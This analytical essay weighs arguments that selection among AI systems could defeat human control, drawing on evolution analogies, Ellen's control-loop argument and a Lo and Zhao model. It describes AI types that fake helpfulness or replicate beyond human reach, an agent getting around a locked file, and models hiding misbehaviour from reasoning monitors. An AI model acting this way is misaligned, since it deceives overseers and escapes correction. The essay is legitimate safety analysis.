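Even if humans were a clear case of misalignment, AI developers might not repeat it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans began advancing faster than evolution for a reason that doesn't apply to AI training. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genome once. Culture let humans pass some of their learning to the next generation. Even if they passed on only one part in 10,000, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes.

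AI developers do not spend nearly all of their computing power on learning that they then throw away, so Pope sees no comparable waste that an AI could end to improve suddenly. To repeat what happened in evolution, developers would have to build a learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more learning than the process that trained it, and then leave it unsupervised. Pope thinks progress could become very fast in other ways, for instance if AI systems helped with AI research, but expects that people could experiment and adjust along the way.

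This is a strong reply to the 2008 comparison, which was about speed. It is weaker against the misalignment version, since a system can acquire the wrong aims gradually. It would also be weaker if developers let AI systems pass on what they had learned to their successors unchecked.

Another proposal is to replace natural selection in the analogy with a breeder. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, developers resemble breeders because they choose both the surroundings and what to reward. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal numbers so that it does better on its examples. Dogs are an encouraging case because they have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of a stress hormone than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Even so, according to the essay, an extremely intelligent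 dog might still replace its owners with better ones.

Breeding fits the takeover version better in one respect, because breeders have goals and can choose among outcomes. The Illinois maize breeders could raise or lower oil content without knowing which alleles were involved. So developers who don't fully understand an AI's internals are not necessarily in natural selection's position. But maize and dogs never became more capable than the people breeding them. Humans are more capable than anything else selection has produced, but selection had no goal-directed control to lose. Neither case has both a controller with goals and a product that can outwit it, the combination that worries people about AI.

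Defenders of the evolution analogy also think that the comparison with breeding leaves out the most important change. A breeder can watch a dog in the kind of home where it will live. Developers can test an AI in many situations, but they can't safely give it the power to overrule everyone and see what it does. A fake opportunity to take power might not fool it, and a small real one might not reveal what it would do with a large one. This is a serious difficulty for testing, but it doesn't depend on evolution and would arise with any powerful agent. For example, nobody could test whether a general would stay loyal in command of an army without giving him command of it.

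*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that selection had a harder task than developers have. Selection could change a person's aims only by changing the genome, which then had to build a brain that would want the same thing in every environment. There may be no genome that could do that for an idea as abstract as reproductive success. AI training, by contrast, adjusts the network directly. The essay on breeding also notes that language models can represent complicated human ideas, but acknowledges that a model can understand what its developers want without being motivated by it.

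Flattery is a useful test because AI systems have already done it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* treats a chatbot that flatters its users as the equivalent of a squirrel that hoards nuts by instinct. The essay on breeding attributes the flattery to the training objective, because developers wanted an assistant that people would enjoy using. If training rewarded flattery, the system learned what it was rewarded for, and the developers should reward something else. If training rewarded real help and the system still learned to flatter, better rewards might not be enough. In both cases the system's behavior differs from what the developers were aiming for, and we can study that mismatch directly without asking how selection shaped squirrels.

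In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson objects that the book's argument would prove too much, because it also applies to our own descendants. Selection and culture will change them too, so if we can predict nothing about what a changed mind will want, we should expect them to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker. A reply in the comments compares values to the design of an engine, which random changes will ruin but an engineer can change while keeping the engine working. That answers Hanson's objection only for descendants whom somebody deliberately guides, and nobody has guided most cultural change so far. Hanson seems right that we can learn at least something about what a creature will want from its history.

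### Who loses in a takeover

The word "takeover" has an older use in biology that does have a clear loser. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith proposed that early life replaced its hereditary material, which he called genetic takeover. The Origin of Life's *Genetic Takeover* explains how this could happen. An organism that relies on one hereditary material makes a second as part of its metabolism. Offspring inherit some of the second material, and differences in it begin to affect how well the offspring do. If the second material can build better bodies than the first, it gradually takes over heredity, and eventually the organisms can do without the original.

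Cairns-Smith suggested that the first hereditary material was clay crystals. The website compares the clay to a booster rocket, because nucleic acids such as DNA may be too complicated to have formed on a lifeless planet but not for an existing organism to make. According to The Origin of Life, it is an open question how many times one hereditary material has taken over from another. In each takeover, the old material would be replaced but the line of descent would continue. Selection would continue too, since it would drive the replacement.

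The roboticist Hans Moravec extended the idea to machines. *After Life* (Moravec 1989) describes people as built "under control of a DNA tape" and learning as a faster kind of evolution. As human culture moved into books and computers, more and more inherited information was stored outside DNA. In *Mind Children*, the 1988 book on which that article draws, Moravec wrote that "the new genetic takeover will be complete" when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. *Human Culture* (Moravec 1989) is subtitled "A Genetic Takeover Underway".

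People disagree about what counts as a takeover. In 2010, two commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued about whether the change from RNA to DNA was one. One thought it might be only an upgrade. The other was considering the whole system in which DNA directs the making of proteins, and thought a change in what genes could do mattered more than a small change in their chemistry. The first replied that this was a takeover of bodies, and that a genetic takeover should mean genes replacing other genes.

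The difference affects whether the old information survives. RNA and DNA are so similar that a sequence in one can serve as a template for the other, so RNA's information could have survived in DNA. Clay crystals and DNA have no such correspondence, so DNA would have had to start largely from scratch. Similarly, the fountain pen is partly a modified quill, as Tyler notes in *Memetic Takeover*, whereas the word processor took over much of the pen's work without being a modified pen.

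In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery that prevents illness and lengthens life. They expect most parents to be delighted to have their children treated, which would show that people care about their children and not about DNA. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection never favoured DNA molecules as such. A body could make extra copies of its genome in every cell using few resources, but selection does not favour this because it would not help the body pass on its traits.

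Both sides have a point. If treated children passed on their traits through the new machinery, and some of those traits led to more descendants, selection would continue. But every human DNA sequence would eventually disappear, and alleles would no longer affect anyone's height or health. Genes would then have lost control, in the difference-making sense, through human choice. People haven't made that choice yet, and even if they did, they wouldn't be overriding the genes' goals, because genes have none.

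Moravec's machines might carry on some of human culture, much as DNA might have carried on the sequences of RNA, or they might keep almost none of it. Either way, selection could continue among the machines if they copied themselves and differences between them affected how many copies each made. The people they replaced would lose whatever control they had over the future, including over which parts of human culture survived.

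## Judging the claim that selection among AI systems could defeat human control

Selection can act on AI systems before they can copy themselves, because people already copy them. A company that likes an AI system runs thousands of copies of it, other companies adapt it, and its developers base the next version on it. Systems that nobody wants disappear. If differences between systems affect how many copies people make, and new versions resemble old ones, then AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Some people conclude that selection will shape AI whatever its makers intend, and that humans could lose control as a result.

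In this argument, the ones who might lose control are people, who have goals and can choose among outcomes. So unlike the argument from human evolution, it doesn't depend on selection ever having controlled anything.

### Hendrycks's argument and the reply from domestication

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published an influential early version of the argument in 2023. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* sets out its two steps. First, AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on them. Second, selection usually favours selfishness. Organisms evolve to help others only in special circumstances, such as when the others are relatives or can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances will apply between humans and highly capable AI, so he expects selfish and domineering systems to spread.

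Suppose two AI agents do office work. When one comes to a locked file, it stops and asks for permission, while the other finds a way around the lock. If customers compare only how much work the agents finish, they will buy more copies of the second, even if its makers want an agent that respects locks.

Boudry and Friederich accept the first step, but point out that Lewontin's conditions are minimal. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and it becomes less so when intelligent agents direct it. They compare AI development to domestication. Dog breeders can make dogs compete fiercely for the chance to breed and still get gentle dogs, if they select for gentleness. An allele that makes a dog obedient is "selfish" in Dawkins's sense, because it spreads by affecting its carriers, but the dog need not be selfish.

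This is a good reply to anyone who infers selfishness from competition alone. If customers refuse to buy agents that get around locks, competition will favour agents that ask for permission. But customers can refuse only if they can tell the two kinds apart, which is hard if both ask for permission whenever somebody is checking.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that selection has less effect when developers copy improvements from one another's systems or redesign a system from scratch, since lines of descent mix and systems change in large steps. Others think that such changes make AI evolution more alarming. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could pass on traits it had acquired and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. The effect on human control depends on who does the designing, since people gain influence over the next generation of AI when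 they make deliberate changes but may lose influence when AI systems make them.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide what counts as fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. The distinction is similar to the one between domestic and wild animals. Boudry and Friederich agree that ecosystem scenarios would be dangerous, because if superintelligent AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without supervision, those that resisted being switched off would tend to spread.

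Boudry, writing in Quillette, thinks we are further from this than Müller and colleagues suggest. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle gives a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that the danger is near. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't use the distinction until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether an AI system and its surroundings together have enough capacity to evolve that controls are justified.

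All these authors treat control mainly as control over reproduction. The Illinois maize breeders had this kind of control when they chose which ears to plant. Müller and colleagues recommend that human control over AI reproduction be centralised, absolute and complete, which is stricter than anything the maize breeders needed. If a few kernels had escaped from the Illinois plots, the high-oil line would still have become oilier. But a program that can copy itself between computers is more like an infection, so a single escape could matter. Most computer viruses already copy themselves without permission. According to Boudry and Friederich, though, these viruses have no source of variation comparable to mutation, so selection has little variation to act on.

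### Ellen's argument that no controller can keep up

Remmelt Ellen thinks that even a careful breeder would eventually fail. *The Control Problem* (2023) presents the argument, which Ellen credits to the systems theorist Forrest Landry, and *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* (2025) gives a fuller version. The argument concerns "fully autonomous" AI, meaning machinery that could maintain itself and replace its own worn-out parts without human help. Such machinery would need its own mines, factories and power stations, and Ellen doesn't expect anyone to build it in the next few years.

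Ellen describes control as a loop of five steps. A controller detects what is happening, models its surroundings, simulates what will happen next, compares the result with the values it is meant to protect, and acts to correct any difference. This is feedback control with prediction added. Something is lost at every step. Sensors miss most events, no model includes everything, and small disturbances can grow into large ones that no simulation predicted.

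Selection works without sensors, so it responds to every physical effect a system has, while a controller can detect and correct only some of them. For example, if the heat a machine part gives off or the chemicals it leaks happen to lead to more parts like it, that kind of part will become more common whether or not anyone has noticed the connection.

The last step concerns the conditions machines need. Making a silicon chip involves melting silicon at over 1,400°C, and chips run best when they are very cold. People can't survive either. Ellen argues that most effects that help machinery multiply will also fall outside the range humans can tolerate. A lethal effect stops helping a part to spread once the controller corrects it. The parts that spread will therefore be those whose lethal effects the controller misses, and they will keep spreading until the Earth is uninhabitable for humans.

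Ellen says that evolution by selection doesn't aim at any fixed outcome. Having only one AI system wouldn't help, on this argument, because its many parts would still vary and replace one another. Ellen thinks Hendrycks's claims about selfishness are roughly right but leave out these physical effects.

### Porter's objections

Mitchell Porter raised several objections in the comments below *The Control Problem*. He argued that machines could use the rest of the solar system instead of the Earth, or might form a symbiosis with living things, as very different organisms have done before. He also said Ellen had not shown that a superintelligent system couldn't keep human-friendly values if somebody managed to give it some.

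Porter asked why people can toilet-train a child but couldn't persuade a civilisation of machines to stay off the Earth. Ellen replied that a child depends on its parents and can do only local damage if it disobeys, but that in a large population of machines, some would stay and multiply even if most left for space. Porter then argued that a more intelligent species can restrain itself collectively for a very long time, citing most Hindus in India, who have long refused to eat cows.

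Ellen's reply about space is good because a few machines that stayed behind could eventually replace those that left. But it assumes that the other machines wouldn't stop them. Ellen also argues that any controller fast enough to police autonomous AI would have to be autonomous AI, and so would need its own controller. This doesn't follow if two systems can check each other, as courts and police sometimes do, although they might also fail together.

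Porter's main objection is that these arguments show "at best" that the problem is unsolvable in practice, not that solving it is logically impossible. Ellen answered that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is a fair point about policy, but whether control is possible in practice depends on how good the controller is, how fast the machinery changes and how much harm people can tolerate.

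### From uncontrolled effects to unsafe outcomes

Ellen accepts that all control is incomplete and says the question is whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control. A thermostat doesn't control the path of a single air molecule, yet it can keep a room within a degree of 20°C, and a computer held *P. putida* near its target without tracking how the bacteria evolved. So being unable to control every effect doesn't by itself mean being unable to keep the outcome within safe bounds. But mutants did escape control in the similar experiment that used light.

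An inspector can eliminate harmful variants of a machine part without catching every one, as long as each inspection removes enough of them. Suppose the variants triple in number between inspections. If the inspector removes 80% of them each time, 0.6 times as many remain as after the previous inspection, so they die out. If the inspector removes only 60%, 1.2 times as many remain, so they spread. The variants die out only if the inspector removes more than about 67% each time.

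Ellen could reply that some variants will be harder to find than others. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful parts at first, and the better inspector can't detect one of them or its copies. After five inspections, about 78 detectable parts will be left, but there will be 243 undetectable ones. Selection has favoured the parts the inspector misses, much as it favoured drug-resistant viruses in the macaque. Ellen is right that this can happen, and it is a serious problem for any fixed method of inspection.

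But the undetectable parts must also be lethal, and must stay undetectable as their effects grow. An effect large enough to kill everyone would first have to change something like the air, the temperature or the food supply. People could measure that change without knowing which part caused it. One of Ellen's own examples is *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of cats, which helps it get from rats into cats. Ellen says that it also infects about 30% of people. Nobody has brought it under control, but it hasn't put human survival at risk.

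It is harder to say whether people could still repair the damage once they noticed it. If the machinery ran its own power stations and defended them, people might see the oxygen level falling but be unable to stop it, like a thermostat with no way to cool a room. So Ellen's argument is more convincing as a warning against giving up the means of correction than as a proof that a controller must fail.

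How long control has to last also matters. Ellen would accept a guaranteed low limit on the chance that the AI causes human extinction over, say, 500 years. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk in a typical year would have to be below about 1 in 50,000. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year, the chance over 500 years would be about 39%. Porter suggested that superhuman robustness might make failures so rare that nobody would expect one even over geological time.

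Ellen also claims that extinction becomes certain in the long run. This would be true if the yearly risk stayed above some fixed level greater than zero. But if the risk were 1% in the first century and halved in every later century, the total would never reach 2%. Ellen's argument doesn't rule out such a decline, and Ellen leaves calculating the actual rates to others.

### A model of humans and AI evolving together

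*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) presents a model that replaces some of these guesses with explicit assumptions. The model treats AI as a population of equal units of computing power, each able to run one copy of a standard AI model. Units that share a policy form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, assumed to last between about three months and a year.

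In each generation, a unit either spends all its resources on producing more units, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour, or gives up a fraction of those resources to provide a service to people, which they call alignment. These terms describe what the units do, so a unit can be aligned in this sense without wanting anything.

Selection can preserve helpfulness to people even though it slightly reduces a unit's reproduction in most generations, because helping can bring a large benefit after a disaster. Units in the same lineage share software and infrastructure, and occasionally a failure hits all of them at once. People then choose which units to restore. If they restore only helpful units, a lineage that has none and can't repair itself dies out at the first such failure.

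Suppose that such a failure happens in one generation in 20 and that helping people uses 10% of a unit's resources. If people never misjudge a unit and the lineage can't restore itself, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has half its units helping people. With the same numbers, selection favours no helping if people judge units correctly less than about 74% of the time. Selection also favours no helping, however well people judge, if a lineage can restore itself at least 53% as well as people can.

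Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity makes the human population grow faster and that self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly or shrink, so the harm to humans is a premise of the model, not a finding. They find that selection can favour some helpfulness, but less than humans need. Within ten human generations, helpfulness reached the level that secured lasting human growth in 52% of runs in one set of 1,000 simulations. These runs differed only in when the shared failures happened, so selection influenced the outcome in this model but did not determine it.

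### Why a harsher penalty can backfire

People in the model can choose which units to restore or reward. As long as AI systems need people's permission to be deployed, people can also penalise units they judge to be self-directed, by reducing how many new units those units can produce. Lo and Zhao mean this second power when they write about human control.

To study it separately, they leave out the shared failures and the rewards and compare four types of AI. The self-directed type behaves as before. The compliant type uses 10% of its resources to actually help people, the display type uses 15% to appear helpful, and the escape type uses 20% to replicate where people can't stop it. People misjudge one in ten self-directed units and one in ten compliant ones, but never catch the other two types.

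For every 1,000 units that a self-directed lineage would produce without a penalty, the four types produce:

| Type | 10% penalty | 30% penalty | 90% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 910 | 730 | 190 |
| Compliant | 891 | 873 | 819 |
| Display | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Escape | 800 | 800 | 800 |

Only the middle penalty favours real compliance. A weak penalty doesn't, because it harms self-directed units less than helping would. If people never made mistakes, any penalty above 10% would be enough. But they fail to punish some self-directed units and punish some compliant ones, so the penalty has to be above about 12.3%.

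The upper bound comes from the same mistakes. Compliant units are sometimes punished wrongly, so a harsher penalty increases their average loss, while the loss from faking stays at 15%. When the penalty is above about 55.6%, compliant units lose more from helping and wrongful punishment combined than the display type loses from faking, so selection favours the display type.

Similarly, farmers weeding rice fields by hand pulled up the barnyard grass they could recognise, and in some places the grass evolved to look like young rice. There is also some evidence from AI. Lo and Zhao cite work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

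The bounds also suggest that people whose penalties aren't working may do better to improve their tests than to increase the penalty. If they judged every unit correctly, there would be no upper bound in this example. If they misjudged more than about 27% of units, no penalty would favour compliance over all three alternatives. Increasing the disadvantage of faking would also help. If it were 19% instead of 15%, compliance would win at every penalty between the lower bound and 100%.

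However, selection in the model is fairly slow. With a 30% penalty, compliant units have an advantage of about 2.7% per generation over units that fake. If 1% of units were compliant and the rest faked, the compliant ones would take about 172 generations, or between 43 and 172 years, to reach half the population. Developers who could recognise a compliant system would copy it and withdraw the others sooner than that. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that human choice can matter more than blind selection, as long as people can recognise what they are choosing.

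Lo and Zhao also consider AI systems that no longer need permission to replicate. If people then treat helpful and self-directed units alike, helping only reduces a unit's replication. If the reduction is 5% per AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, a fully helpful lineage shrinks in that time to about 8% of its former size relative to a self-directed one. This would happen even if people had earlier succeeded in making AI helpful. These figures depend on simple assumptions, including that units act independently, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

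### Losing control without a new controller

Chin and colleagues define control as being able to set a goal and reliably achieve it. Others use somewhat different definitions. Ellen's controller has to keep the effects of machinery within limits that humans can survive. For Boudry, Müller and their colleagues, people have control if they decide which systems reproduce, and in Lo and Zhao's model, they have it if they can penalise replication. People could decide which AI systems reproduce and still fail to achieve their goal, because they might choose systems that fake the behaviour they want.

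Chin and colleagues also point out that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone can be enough. Hospitals already face a biological version of this when bacteria on a ward become resistant to every available antibiotic and doctors can no longer reliably cure infections. The doctors have lost control of an outcome, even though the bacteria haven't acquired a goal and nothing else has taken control of the ward.

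The same could happen with AI. Suppose the supermarkets in a city use AI agents to order food, and each chain keeps the agents that waste the least. Over several years, agents that keep almost nothing in reserve replace those that keep more. Then a snowstorm closes the main roads, and the shelves are empty for a week. The city's residents wanted a reliable food supply and no longer have one. Selection among the agents helped cause this, so it had difference-making control over the food supply. It did not have goal-directed control, because neither selection nor any of the agents aimed to empty the shelves.

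Chin and colleagues mention the objection that people can't lose control of AI because they never had it. Whether or not that is true, the people in this example did control their food supply, so their loss is real, unlike selection's supposed loss of control over humans. They could also regain control of the food supply without controlling the agents, for instance by keeping a public store of food. This is another reason to doubt that people must control every effect of AI to protect what they care about.

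Such a loss might be hard to notice, as the display type shows. With a 90% penalty, the AI population would look almost perfectly helpful while doing nothing for anyone. People would still set the penalty, and no AI system would be in charge of them, but they could no longer get the help they wanted by penalizing unhelpfulness. As long as AI systems needed permission to replicate, people could fix this by reducing the penalty or improving their tests. If the systems could replicate without permission, changing the penalty would make no difference.
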